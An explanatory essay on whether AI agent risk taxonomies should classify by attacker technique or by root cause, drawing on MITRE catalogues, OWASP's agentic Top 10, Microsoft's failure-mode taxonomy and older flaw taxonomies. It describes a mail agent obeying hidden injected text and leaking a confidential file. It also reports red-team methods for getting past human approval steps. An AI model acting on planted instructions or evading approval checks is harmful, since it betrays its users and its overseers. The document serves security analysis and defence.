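# Should AI agent risk taxonomies classify by attacker technique or by root cause?

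## What is the difference between a technique, a weakness and a consequence?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as mail, code execution or web browsing. Companies, researchers and security organisations publish taxonomies that sort the risks of these agents into named categories. The categories are often of different kinds, with one naming something an attacker does, another a flaw in the product and another a harm to the user. The two main ways to sort the risks are by the attacker's technique and by the root cause of the failure. People in software security have argued over much the same choice for about fifty years, and most of the vocabulary comes from that field.

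A *technique* is what an attacker does to reach a goal, such as planting instructions in a document that an agent will read. A *weakness* is a condition in a product or its design that can contribute to vulnerabilities, such as a missing authorization check (one that confirms the person asking for something is allowed to have it). A *vulnerability* is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a particular product that someone can exploit to cause harm, such as a missing authorization check in one release of a company's payroll program. A *consequence* is the harm that results, such as disclosed data or deleted files. An *incident* is an event in which a deployed system caused harm or nearly did, with or without an attacker. The *root cause* of a failure is the underlying weakness or weaknesses whose removal would have prevented it, though people disagree about whether there is ever only one.

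A single sentence can contain several of these. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that maintains several of the standard catalogues in computer security, teaches analysts to separate them. *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* uses the example of a flaw in a fictional product that lets an "unauthenticated attacker" read sensitive data through an "insecure direct object reference". The last phrase names the weakness, which is that the program fetches whatever record a request points to without checking who is asking. Reading sensitive data is the impact. "Unauthenticated attacker" is a prerequisite, meaning that it describes who can carry out the attack. MITRE warns analysts not to mistake such phrases for descriptions of a missing check.

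### SQL injection in five catalogues

Many programs keep their data in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a web page lets people search their own items by name. The program builds its query by pasting the search text, between quotation marks, into a ready-made command. An attacker types `name' OR 'a'='a` into the search box. The quotation mark after `name` ends the search text early, so the database executes the rest of the input as part of the command instead of treating it as data. That part adds an alternative condition that is always true, so the query returns every item in the table, whoever owns it.

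Security people use the name "SQL injection" for both a weakness and an attack. MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a catalogue of weaknesses, describes a product that builds an SQL command from outside input and fails to neutralize the characters that could change the command's meaning. Its formal title is "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command", and it lists "SQL injection" as an alternate term, calling it "a common attack-oriented phrase". MITRE's *CAPEC-66*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks, is titled simply "SQL Injection" and mostly describes what an attacker does. The attacker surveys the application, tries quotation marks and other special characters in each input field, guesses at the query behind the field, and refines the input until the database reveals information.

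Both entries list consequences in a separate table, and the two tables are largely the same: the attacker may read data, change it, gain privileges or run commands. MITRE keeps harms out of its list of attacks on principle. MITRE's *New to CAPEC?* explains that the catalogue has no entry for denial of service (making a system unavailable) because it is a result that many different attacks can produce.

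The two entries belong to a family of five catalogues that recur throughout the debate about agents.

- **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public list that gives each known vulnerability an identifier. CVE-2006-5525, for instance, is an SQL injection vulnerability in PHP-Nuke, a program for running websites, whose filter against forbidden input attackers could get past by adding comment marks to a blocked word.
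- **CWE** (Common Weakness Enumeration) is MITRE's catalogue of weakness types, more than 900 of them. CWE-89 covers the faulty query-building in PHP-Nuke and in any other product that has the same fault.
- **CAPEC** (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) is MITRE's catalogue of ways to exploit weaknesses. One attack pattern may exploit several weaknesses, together or singly, so its entries do not pair off neatly with those in CWE.
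- **ATT&CK** is MITRE's catalogue of what intruders do in computer networks, arranged by tactic (a short-term goal) and technique (the means to it). MITRE's *ATT&CK Comparison* gives SQL injection as an example of CAPEC's subject matter, and for ATT&CK gives examples such as moving from one machine to the next and carrying data out.
- **ATLAS** (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a similar catalogue of tactics and techniques for AI systems, which MITRE modelled on ATT&CK. The nearest thing in it to SQL injection is prompt injection.

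The first two catalogues are formally linked. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require every record to state the "type or cause" of the vulnerability, and say it should use CWE for this. A record may give more than one type or cause. The rules also forbid the organisations that assign identifiers from granting or refusing one solely because the technology is artificial intelligence, so a flaw in an agent can enter the list on the same terms as a flaw in a web server.

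*Prompt injection* means feeding a language model text that it treats as instructions, against the wishes of its developer or user. In the direct form, the attacker enters the text into the model's input. In the indirect form, the text is in content that the system retrieves. The *Indirect* entry in MITRE's ATLAS mentions text from databases and websites, which may be hidden from the user.

"Prompt injection", like "SQL injection", is used for both a technique and a weakness. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes a technique in which an adversary crafts malicious input that makes the model act in unintended ways. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses the term for a class of vulnerability. Developers join their own instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the model's answer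 as if a firm boundary had separated the two, though current language models enforce none. Two specialists can therefore agree that an incident "was prompt injection" while one means the attack and the other means the system's design.

### Definitions that MITRE had to reconcile

Some of this confusion is older than AI agents and arose in the catalogues themselves. In July 2022 Alec Summers, an engineer at MITRE, wrote to the CAPEC community that CWE and CAPEC had developed separately and on different timelines, so some of their key terms did not match. He asked for comments on common definitions of vulnerability, weakness and attack pattern. His draft called a weakness a type of flaw or defect "inserted during a product lifecycle". One correspondent changed "inserted" to "overlooked". Covert, in *CWE/CAPEC Definitions*, kept that change and also edited the draft so that an attack pattern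 could exploit "a weakness or vulnerability".

Later that year Summers reported that "weakness" had drawn the most comment of the three terms. The new draft dropped flaws and defects and defined a weakness as "a condition" in a component that could, under the right circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* now has that wording almost unchanged. It suits language models better than the first draft would have. A model's tendency to follow instructions that it finds in a document is a condition, though no programmer inserted or overlooked it in the way that a programmer forgets to check an input.

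The terms have not fully settled since. The glossary still defines a vulnerability as a flaw resulting from "a weakness", while the CVE Program's definition now has "one or more weaknesses". It also defines a consequence as a fault, a behaviour that is always incorrect, although individual CWE entries use the word in its more usual sense and list harms. The definitions of attack and weakness also depend on each other. An attack pattern is by definition a way of exploiting a weakness, and according to MITRE's CAPEC glossary, a weakness becomes a vulnerability because an exploit for it exists, "even if only theoretical". Technique and weakness describe different aspects of a case, but nobody can describe one in much detail without mentioning the other.

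### A mail agent leaks a file

A hypothetical case shows how the three differ. An office worker uses an agent that can read her inbox, open files on the company's shared drive and send mail in her name. A stranger sends her a message that appears to be about a meeting. The message also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the draft merger agreement and send it to an outside address. When she asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail, it puts the full text of each message into the model's prompt, next to her request. The model treats the hidden text as another instruction, finds the agreement and forwards it to the stranger.

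The technique is indirect prompt injection. The stranger never had access to the agent and only had to get it to read a text.

The consequence is disclosure: a confidential document is in the hands of someone who should not have it.

The weakness is harder to name, because there are at least three candidates. The system does not keep instructions and data apart, so the agent can treat a sentence in a stranger's message as a request from the user. The agent also has more access than its task needs, since summarising an inbox doesn't require opening the shared drive. This seems to be common. MITRE's *ATLAS* notes that AI agents often have more permissions than standard user accounts. Finally, nothing checks outgoing mail. A rule requiring the user's approval before any attachment went to a new outside address would have stopped the file.

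Removing any one of the three would have prevented this leak, so each could be called the root cause under the definition above. CWE calls a set of weaknesses a *composite* when all of them must be present for a vulnerability to arise, so eliminating any one makes it unexploitable. In a *chain*, one weakness creates the conditions for the next, and the CWE glossary identifies the first link as the root cause. The mail agent looks more like a composite, since the model's confusion of data with instructions did not give the agent its wide access. An engineer might still pick one of the three as the most fundamental or the easiest to repair, but that choice doesn't follow from the facts of the leak.

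Changing one part of the story at a time shows that the labels can vary independently. If the hidden line had told the agent to delete the inbox, the technique would be the same but the consequence would be lost data. If there had been no hidden line and the worker had asked the agent to send the agreement to a colleague called Anna, the agent might have picked the wrong Anna from the address book. The consequence would again be disclosure, and the missing check on outgoing mail would again be a weakness, but there would be no attacker and so no technique to record. Both versions are incidents, as is a third in which the mail server rejects the attachment for its size, because the harm nearly occurred.

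Three people at the company need different answers about what happened. The analyst who watches for attacks needs to know what the stranger did and whether anyone is doing it now. If the incident is labeled "indirect prompt injection", she can look for invisible text in incoming messages, or for an agent that sends mail just after reading a message from outside. The label "disclosure" doesn't help her, because by then the document is already out. The engineer who maintains the agent has to change something, so the stranger's method is useful to him only as far as it helps him trace the problem to the prompt, the permissions or the missing approval step. The manager who counts losses needs to know that one confidential document got out, and whether that happens more often than it did last year. The manager may therefore count a leak through a hidden instruction together with a leak to the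 wrong Anna.

### Detection, mitigation and tracking

People expect a classification of agent risks to support three jobs, one for each of these needs, and MITRE built its catalogues with some of them in mind. ATT&CK grew out of exercises in which one team imitated known intruders on part of MITRE's own network while another tried to catch them. The main measure of success, according to Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) in *MITRE ATT&CK*, was how well the defenders detected documented adversary behaviour. MITRE makes a different case for classifying by root cause, arguing that assigning each vulnerability to its underlying weakness helps developers remove whole classes of flaw and lets analysts follow trends, such as how large a problem memory errors are compared with injection.

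The entries on SQL injection don fully follow this division, which would give detection to technique and the other two jobs to root cause. CWE-89 includes a long section on detection, most of it about finding the faulty code before anyone attacks it. CAPEC-66 names a warning sign of an attack in progress, a surge of malformed database queries. Both entries recommend parameterized queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command.

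*Detection* means noticing an attack or failure, during or after the event, from what the system's operators can observe. *Mitigation* means changing the product or its surroundings so that the failure cannot recur, or does less damage if it does. *Tracking* means counting incidents over time, so different people must give the same case the same label, and the label must keep its meaning over the years.

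## What do today's agent risk lists actually classify?

In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, one of the most widely used lists of agent risks. OWASP is a non-profit community known mainly for its Top 10 of web application risks. OWASP (2025) calls the agent list a "globally peer-reviewed framework" for people who build and defend agents. The entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, after the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that compiled them.

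### The OWASP list, entry by entry

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the list's leaders, defines each entry in a sentence. These definitions come from the release candidate, in which ASI01 was also called "Agent Behavior Hijack" and ASI06 was called "Memory & Context Injection". The table below uses the final names. It labels each entry as a technique, weakness or consequence, depending on which the definition mainly describes, or as a mixture if the definition gives two of them about equal weight.

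| Entry | Kind | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 "Agent Goal Hijack" | Technique (arguable) | "Attackers manipulate an agent's natural-language input" |
| ASI02 "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" | Mixture of technique and consequence | "using prompt manipulation"; "resulting in data exfiltration" |
| ASI03 "Identity and Privilege Abuse" | Weakness (arguable) | "Weak scoping and dynamic delegation allow privilege escalation" |
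| ASI04 "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" | Mixture of technique and weakness | "Poisoned or impersonated tools"; "unverified sources" |
| ASI05 "Unexpected Code Execution (RCE)" | Mixture of weakness and technique (arguable) | "Unsafe code generation"; "triggered by crafted prompts" |
| ASI06 "Memory & Context Poisoning" | Technique | "Adversaries poison"; "to plant false knowledge" |
| ASI07 "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" | Weakness | "Lack of encryption, authentication, or semantic validation" |
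| ASI08 "Cascading Failures" | Consequence (arguable) | "propagates across interlinked agents, amplifying harm" |
| ASI09 "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" | Technique (arguable) | "Attackers exploit user over-trust in agent outputs" |
| ASI10 "Rogue Agents" | Consequence (arguable) | "Compromised or malicious agents deviate from intended goals" |

That makes three techniques, two weaknesses, two consequences and three mixtures. OWASP does not label its entries with these categories, so the count is an interpretation of its definitions. A stricter reader could classify nearly all ten entries as mixtures, because most of the definitions describe a cause and then its result.

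Six of the labels are arguable. ASI01 is a technique in the slides, but a training course from the security company Snyk, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, gives a fuller definition that includes a weakness: agents "cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from attacker-controlled content". NIST, the US standards agency, also traces the hijacking of agents to systems that do not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The slide for ASI03 begins with a weakness, weak scoping, which means permissions broader than the task needs. But the entry's name uses the word "abuse", and Snyk describes it as something that "exploits" trust and delegation to gain access, which both suggest a technique.

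ASI09 covers more than attacker technique. In Snyk's version, "adversaries or misaligned designs" may take advantage of the user's trust, so a badly designed product would qualify even without an attacker. ASI08 and ASI10 are consequences only in a loose sense, since neither names a final harm such as disclosed data. ASI08 describes how a fault spreads, and ASI10 describes how an agent behaves after something else has gone wrong. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's glossary entry, explicitly excludes the initial intrusion from ASI10.

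The label for ASI05 can depend on word order. The slide starts with unsafe code generation and mentions crafted prompts as the trigger. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* reverses the sentence so that crafted prompts "trigger unsafe code generation", which makes it read like a technique.

OWASP also publishes AIVSS, a system for scoring the severity of agent vulnerabilities. In the handbook, OWASP acknowledges that the ASI categories "emphasize attacker techniques and failure modes", whereas AIVSS uses classes of vulnerability in the system. The handbook matches every ASI entry with one main AIVSS risk and two overlapping ones. Rogue agents have no AIVSS class of their own because OWASP regards them as a condition that emerges when access control, traceability and goal enforcement have failed. One of the ten AIVSS classes, "Agent Identity Impersonation", is still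 named after an attack.

### Where the mail agent's leak would go

In the hypothetical leak, a mail agent followed a stranger's hidden instruction and sent out a draft merger agreement. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI01 with almost the same case, a variant of the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In this variant, a user asks for a summary of an email thread, and the agent sends earlier messages and attachments to an outsider. ASI01 is therefore the obvious place for the leak.

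The leak also fits other entries. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public reports of agent failures and vulnerabilities and sets a rule for the minimum evidence a record needs to receive each OWASP code. The leak meets the rule for ASI01 because an attacker's text redirected the agent. It also meets the rule for ASI02, which requires that the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely but within its privileges, and this agent had permission to open the shared drive and to send mail.

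Three more are arguable:

- ASI03 covers the abuse of inherited privileges. The agent reached the agreement through the access that the office worker had given it, though nobody stole a credential or raised a permission.
- ASI06 requires corrupted "stored or retrievable context" that affects what the agent does later. An inbox is retrievable, and the stranger did put something harmful into it. However, Snyk's definition speaks of corruption that persists across sessions, and this one needed only a single summary.
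- ASI10 applies to an agent that behaves harmfully outside its intended function. Sending a confidential draft to a stranger is outside the function of a mail assistant, but one obeyed instruction is thin evidence of a rogue agent.

The remaining five entries do not fit the leak, because nobody tampered with a component, no code ran, there was no second agent, the failure did not spread, and the agent took the harmful step without the worker's approval. The leak therefore fits two entries clearly and up to five on a generous reading. None of the entries that might fit is named after the missing check on outgoing mail, which might be the easiest thing to fix. OWASP's AIVSS handbook does mention the lack of a mechanism that pauses an agent for human verification, as one of many risks under tool misuse.

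Such overlap is common in real cases. Kumar and colleagues found 451 of their records within the list's scope and gave them 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each. Of those records, 350 (about 78%) have more than one code. These figures partly reflect their method, which assigns every code that the evidence supports. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

Filing cases under an entry can change what the entry means. OWASP's definition of ASI07 describes missing encryption or authentication between agents, but the registry's rule requires a message that someone has injected, spoofed, replayed, intercepted or altered. A system whose agents exchange unprotected messages therefore meets the definition, but it doesn't meet the rule until someone attacks those messages. The entry has changed from a weakness to an attack technique, probably because a public report is more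 likely to describe what an attacker did than what the product lacked.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their faults, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues). The taxonomy classifies 27 failure modes in two ways. It divides them into 16 security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, and 11 safety failures, which typically harm users or society. It also separates 10 "novel" failures, which had appeared only in agents, from 17 "existing" ones, which other AI systems already had but which matter more in agents.

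The first axis sorts failures by the kind of harm they do and the second by when they first appeared, so neither separates attacker techniques from system weaknesses. The cell for existing security failures contains both. "Targeted knowledge base poisoning" and XPIA (cross-domain prompt injection, Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection) are techniques, while "incorrect permissions" and "insufficient isolation" are weaknesses. Bryan and colleagues put most consequences in a separate list of eight effects, such as denial of service and user harm, but the separation is incomplete, since they list "organizational knowledge loss" as a failure mode and "knowledge loss" as an effect.

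Some of the failure modes cause others. The authors consider XPIA potentially the most significant, partly because it can lead to the rest. Their case study is an email assistant with long-term memory. An attacker puts commands in an ordinary-looking email, the commands corrupt the assistant's memory, and the attacker then uses the corrupted memory to extract data. Anyone classifying that attack would need at least the labels "XPIA" and "memory poisoning".

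Version 2 followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven additions.

| New failure mode | Kind | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | Technique | A compromised plugin, prompt template or tool feeds the agent hostile instructions |
| Goal hijacking | Technique | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal |
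| Inter-agent trust escalation | Mixture | A compromised agent overstates its permissions, and the agent in charge does not verify them |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Technique | Content on a screen looks innocuous to people but carries instructions for the agent |
| Session context contamination | Technique | An adversary introduces data early in a session to bias later steps |
| MCP / plugin abuse | Technique (arguable) | Attacks through the protocols that connect agents to tools, such as the Model Context Protocol |
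| Capability / architecture disclosure | Consequence (arguable) | The agent reveals its tools, its prompt structure or the logic that triggers approval |

Five of the seven are techniques and none is purely a weakness. Plugin abuse is arguable because the entry groups attacks by where they happen. Disclosure is a harm in itself but also a step towards further attacks, and Microsoft found that many of its highest-impact attacks depended on it. Microsoft added goal hijacking because, in its view, version 1 had not sufficiently distinguished "the mechanism of compromise" from the objective of redirecting the agent. It dealt with this difference between a method and its result by adding another entry to the same list.

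Microsoft based the new version on twelve months of attacks by its red team on deployed agents. It reports that these attacks confirmed some predictions of version 1, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. Of the original entries, red teamers most consistently exploited the bypassing of human approval. They wore users down with repeated requests, took advantage of agents that asked for approval only sometimes, or split an action into steps too small to seem worth reviewing. In several tests, an outside input led to stolen data or access to further systems with no human involved after the agent had started. Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way in, and testers often combined it with memory poisoning. Microsoft does not name the falsified predictions in its announcement, and it describes frequencies in words such as "very high", so readers cannot work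 out how common each failure was.

### Who made the lists, and how

OWASP (2025) says its list took more than a year to develop, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. A review board included people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, and Sotiropoulos names Airbus, JPMorgan and the UK's financial regulator among the organisations consulted. OWASP says the list is largely based on the AIVSS risks.

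OWASP calls the outcome "data-driven guidance", but neither announcement reports a vote or a count of incidents that decided which ten risks to include. They describe expert judgement, with drafts, comments and review. OWASP did survey AIVSS contributors in December 2025 on the severity of its ten risks. They ranked access control violations first, a category closer to a weakness than to a technique. Tool misuse, which heads the handbook's own severity ranking, ranked in the upper middle. The average scores were close together, spanning at most 31% of the available range, so the experts did not strongly agree on the order.

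Microsoft also relied on experts, but did more testing of its own. It built version 1 from failures its red team had found in the company's agents, then had teams across the company review it and interviewed outside practitioners.

Neither organisation has explained why its list contains so many attack names, so the reasons have to be inferred. One is that much of the evidence consists of attacks. In their announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a named case to six of the ten entries, including EchoLeak for ASI01 and an exploit of the AutoGPT agent for ASI05. They present the risks as lived experience, but some of the cases are demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues class EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. Someone who demonstrates an attack naturally names it after what they did. Red teams do the same, which would explain why Microsoft's list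 focused more on techniques after a year of red teaming.

Attack names such as "SQL injection" are also easy to recognise, which is a good reason to use them in a list meant for a wide audience. The press release for the agent list names behaviour hijacking, tool misuse and privilege abuse first, and presents them as ways attackers can subvert an agent. This is consistent with choosing names for familiarity, but nobody seems to have tested whether readers remember these names better than one like "missing separation of instructions and data".

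A third possible reason is commercial, since many contributors sell defences. The review board included the chief technology officer of Zenity, an agent security company, and one of the list's leaders worked at Tenable, another security firm. OWASP published endorsements with the list, including one from HUMAN that calls the risks "the threats HUMAN has been preparing the industry for" and recommends the company's own product. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches features of the company's software to ASI numbers. In September, OWASP (2026) announced four more industry sponsors and a new edition of its separate list for language model applications.

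No document shows that commercial interests influenced the choice of names. Vendors can sell protection against weaknesses as well as against attacks, and Palo Alto Networks advertises features for permissions and hidden components alongside those for hijacked goals. Contributors such as NIST and the Alan Turing Institute don't sell such products. The use of demonstrations as evidence is the better-supported explanation for the names, but commercial interests could also have played a part, particularly since Microsoft sells security software too.

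### Does it matter if an awareness list is not a taxonomy?

The makers can reasonably reply that a list meant to raise awareness does not need clean categories. OWASP says its Top 10 project for language models and agents is aimed at "identifying, documenting, and raising awareness" of critical risks, and it offers the agent list as a "clear starting point". OWASP also states in the AIVSS handbook that some repetition between entries is intentional, because real agent risks overlap. Microsoft calls its list a taxonomy but asks builders to treat it as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". Builders are meant to ask whether each failure mode could occur in their system and which control would catch it. Overlap does little harm in that exercise, since at worst an engineer considers the same problem twice.

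The reply is weaker for other uses, some of which OWASP encourages. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call the list "the benchmark for agentic security" and a "shared language", and they launched it with a programme that offers certification to organisations that implement it.

Researchers use such lists to measure coverage. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) presents a guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's inputs and actions for danger, and reports that its categories cover six of the ten agentic entries, or 60%. The six include all three entries that describe techniques but neither of the two that describe consequences. The four missing entries are the supply chain, communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. Such a percentage treats the entries as separate and equal parts of the danger, which the mail agent's leak shows they are not. A filter that blocked the hidden sentence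 would deal with one attack, but that could count as progress on ASI01, ASI02 and perhaps three more entries.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) is more careful about coverage. Its benchmark represents 11 of the 25 categories in two other OWASP lists, one for language models and an earlier one of threats to agents. The paper counts a category as represented if at least one attack in the benchmark falls under it, so it doesn't claim to cover every variant.

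Compliance tools need even more from the list. LatticeFlow's *OWASP Agentic Top 10* turns entries into controls and links the controls to evaluations that an agent can pass or fail. ASI01 names an attack, so LatticeFlow had to identify what to fix. It gives the entry four controls, one of which is to treat all natural-language input as untrusted. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes entries from the list in a governance framework for financial firms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses the OWASP lists among its catalogues of threats to examine which AI losses insurance policies cover, although most ASI names do not identify a loss.

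*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) acknowledges that the OWASP lists turn scattered research into testable categories, but objects that they give too little detail on how attacks appear and are hard to convert into controls. Cisco was promoting its own taxonomy, but the first objection bears on detection and the second on mitigation. On tracking, Kumar and colleagues say the codes they assigned are useful for finding similar cases and checking what a test covers, but advise against using the totals to estimate how common each risk is.

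## What did fifty years of classifying software flaws show?

Computer security researchers faced overlapping categories and doubtful totals long before AI agents existed. They first tried to classify software flaws in the 1970s, when they studied operating systems, the programs that run a computer and keep its users from interfering with each other. Early analysts had searched these systems for flaws and patched what they found. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) reports that this work rarely ended, because more flaws kept appearing and some patches introduced new ones.

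### RISOS and Protection Analysis

The RISOS project (Research Into Secure Operating Systems), at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, published its final report in 1976. It divided the flaws of operating systems into seven classes. Bishop, in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, gives an example of each:

1. **Incomplete parameter validation.** A program uses a number as a position in a list without checking that the list is that long.
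2. **Inconsistent parameter validation.** The routine for sharing a file accepts blanks in its name, but the routine for ending the sharing does not.
3. **Implicit sharing of privileged or confidential data.** A program signals secrets to another by varying the load on the machine.
4. **Asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization.** The system checks permission for a file and opens it in two separate steps, so someone can swap the file in between.
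5. **Inadequate identification, authentication or authorization.** The system runs a program by name alone, and someone has supplied a different program with that name.
6. **Violable prohibition or limit.** A user can change data outside the area reserved for that user.
7. **Exploitable logic error.** A user stops a program from opening a critical file, and the routine that handles the error grants the user extra rights.

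The RISOS researchers assigned 17 real flaws from three operating systems to one class each. Most of the classes name a mistake in the system, but "violable prohibition or limit" is closer to a result, since it records that a user got past a boundary but not why. Bishop describes a flaw that fits both this class and the first RISOS class. A program gives the operating system an address in protected memory, and the system changes the data there without checking the address. The broken limit is a result of the missing check.

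The Protection Analysis project, at the University of Southern California, aimed to automate the search for flaws. Its researchers recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems and looked for patterns that a program could search for. They began with ten categories and merged them into four: domain errors (leaks across a boundary that should be closed), validation errors, naming errors and serialization errors. The researchers thought the method worked well when people applied it, but they could not automate it. They never published their database, which no longer exists, so nobody can reclassify its cases under a newer scheme.

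### Fifty flaws and three questions

Landwehr and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory collected 50 previously published flaws and asked how each one entered the system, when it entered, and where in the system it appeared. Each question is an *axis*, a way to classify cases independently of the other questions, so every flaw has a place on all three.

| Axis | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
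| Genesis (how) | Inadvertent 32, malicious 10, intentional but not malicious 8 |
| Time of introduction (when) | Development 38, operation 9, maintenance 3 |
| Location (where) | Operating system 35, supporting programs 11, hardware 3, application 1 |

Landwehr and colleagues chose the questions for practical reasons. If most flaws are accidents, a company can spend more on code review, but if people plant them deliberately, it may do better to hire more trustworthy programmers. They warned that their 50 cases were not a random sample and supported no strong claims about flaws in general. They also wrote that a taxonomy "implicitly embodies a theory" of the things it sorts, so it is never neutral.

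Nine of the 50 flaws are Trojan horses, programs that pose as something useful while abusing the user's rights, and most of these are viruses, which copy themselves into other programs. John Howard, who wrote a 1997 thesis on internet security incidents, objected that a virus in a system is not the flaw. In *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, a 2005 paper from IBM, Weber, Karger and Paradkar report his argument and agree that the flaw is whatever defect let the virus in.

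This early case of classifying an attack as a weakness affects the figures. Without the nine Trojan horses, the number of flaws introduced during operation falls from nine to one. A manager reading the original table might conclude that almost a fifth of flaws arise after a system goes into use. In Howard's view, those systems already had the defects before the attackers arrived.

Landwehr and colleagues were consistent, since they defined a flaw as any part of a program that can make the system violate its security requirements, including parts that someone inserted on purpose. They also considered whether the flaw is that the system lets users install programs at all. They judged this a flaw in an air traffic control system, but thought it would be absurd to forbid the owner of a personal computer to install software. Whether a permission counts as a weakness therefore depends on what the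 system is for.

### Aslam and Krsul

In a 1995 thesis at Purdue University, Taimur Aslam divided flaws in the Unix operating system into coding faults, operational faults (such as a file installed with the wrong permissions) and environment faults. He tried to remove the guesswork from classification by writing questions for each category, so that an analyst's answers would lead to exactly one. *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, by Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw, later called it the only precise scheme of those it reviewed.

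Aslam designed the scheme for a database in which a flaw's class was one field among several. According to *VAOS*, Shaieb and Hale's comparison of ten vulnerability databases, the other fields included consequence, detection technique and a description of the fix.

Aslam's classification left out the programmer's intent because it can be hard to establish. Weber and colleagues accepted this for a database, but not for designing tools that search code for flaws, which was their purpose. One such tool checked whether programmers had compared numbers from users with a limit, but not whether the limit was correct. It found many accidental flaws, but a programmer who wanted to hide a flaw could defeat it by adding a useless comparison. Intent therefore affects which detection methods work, even if nobody can prove afterwards what the programmer intended.

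Krsul (1998), in *Software Vulnerability Analysis*, another Purdue thesis, classified vulnerabilities by the false assumptions programmers make about the environment where their software will run. He found the earlier classifications ambiguous. Some, for example, classified a fault by its fix. Krsul noted that programmers can often fix a fault in more than one way, so it has no unique class until someone has issued a fix. The search for a root cause has the same problem, since any of three different repairs would have prevented the mail agent's leak.

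### Bishop and Bailey's critique

*A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) is the most thorough critique of these schemes. Its model is biological classification, which places every species in exactly one group at each level, from kingdom down to genus, and always places two animals of the same species together. Bishop and Bailey wanted each vulnerability to have a single position too. They also required a well-defined decision procedure, meaning fixed steps that an analyst follows to find that position.

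They expected such a taxonomy to help designers anticipate flaws, help analysts find them, show what related flaws have in common so that people can prevent them, and help a monitor detect when someone exploits one. Giving each flaw a unique position would also let researchers count the known flaws of each kind and decide where to concentrate their efforts. People now expect agent taxonomies to do three similar jobs: detection, mitigation and tracking.

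Bishop and Bailey argued that RISOS, Protection Analysis and Aslam's scheme all failed the test, because one flaw could fall into several classes under each of them. Bishop's *Vulnerabilities Analysis* works through the example of a flaw in `fingerd`, made famous by the Internet worm of 1988. `fingerd` answered requests for information about a computer's users. It reserved 512 bytes of memory for the name in a request but did not check the name's length. Nearby memory held the return address, which tells the computer where to continue after it has read the name. An attacker could send 536 bytes, of which the first 512 contained a small program and the last 24 overwrote the return address so that it pointed to that program. The computer then ran the attacker's program, which opened a command line.

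Bishop classified this flaw from three points of view and at several levels of abstraction. For Protection Analysis, he used Peter Neumann's later arrangement of its categories. He applied Aslam's scheme at only one level because it covers only implementation faults.

| Level and point of view | Protection Analysis | RISOS | Aslam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, `fingerd` | Improper validation | Incomplete parameter validation | Boundary condition error |
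| Low, attacker's program | Improper choice of operand | Violable prohibition or limit | Boundary condition error |
| Low, operating system | Improper isolation of implementation detail | Inadequate authorization | Environment fault |
| Higher, `fingerd` | Improper validation | Inadequate authorization | |
| Higher, operating system | Improper change | Asynchronous validation | |
| Highest, whole system | Improper choice of initial protection domain | Inadequate authorization | |

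Each label has a reason. At the low level, `fingerd` failed to check its input, and the attacker's program could send a message that was too long because nothing limited it. The operating system let a user write where users should not write, then ran data as a program. At a higher level, the return address is a separate object, which changed unexpectedly. At the highest level, the system allowed a change to a value on which its security depended. Bishop adds that this last description would be wrong at the level of the code, since the machine's design requires the return address to be in the same writable area as the input.

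Aslam's questions produce a definite answer for each point of view, but they give the analyst no way to choose between points of view. Bishop considered recording three classes for every flaw, one for each point of view. He rejected this because the classes overlap, so analysts would often disagree about which class to record for each.

### What the critique defeats

Bishop and Bailey's argument shows that not every flaw has a single correct class. It is a much weaker objection to classification by cause, because the labels in the table do not contradict one another. The program failed to check the length of the name, and the machine ran data as a program. A length check would have stopped this attack, and so would preventing the machine from running anything stored among its input.

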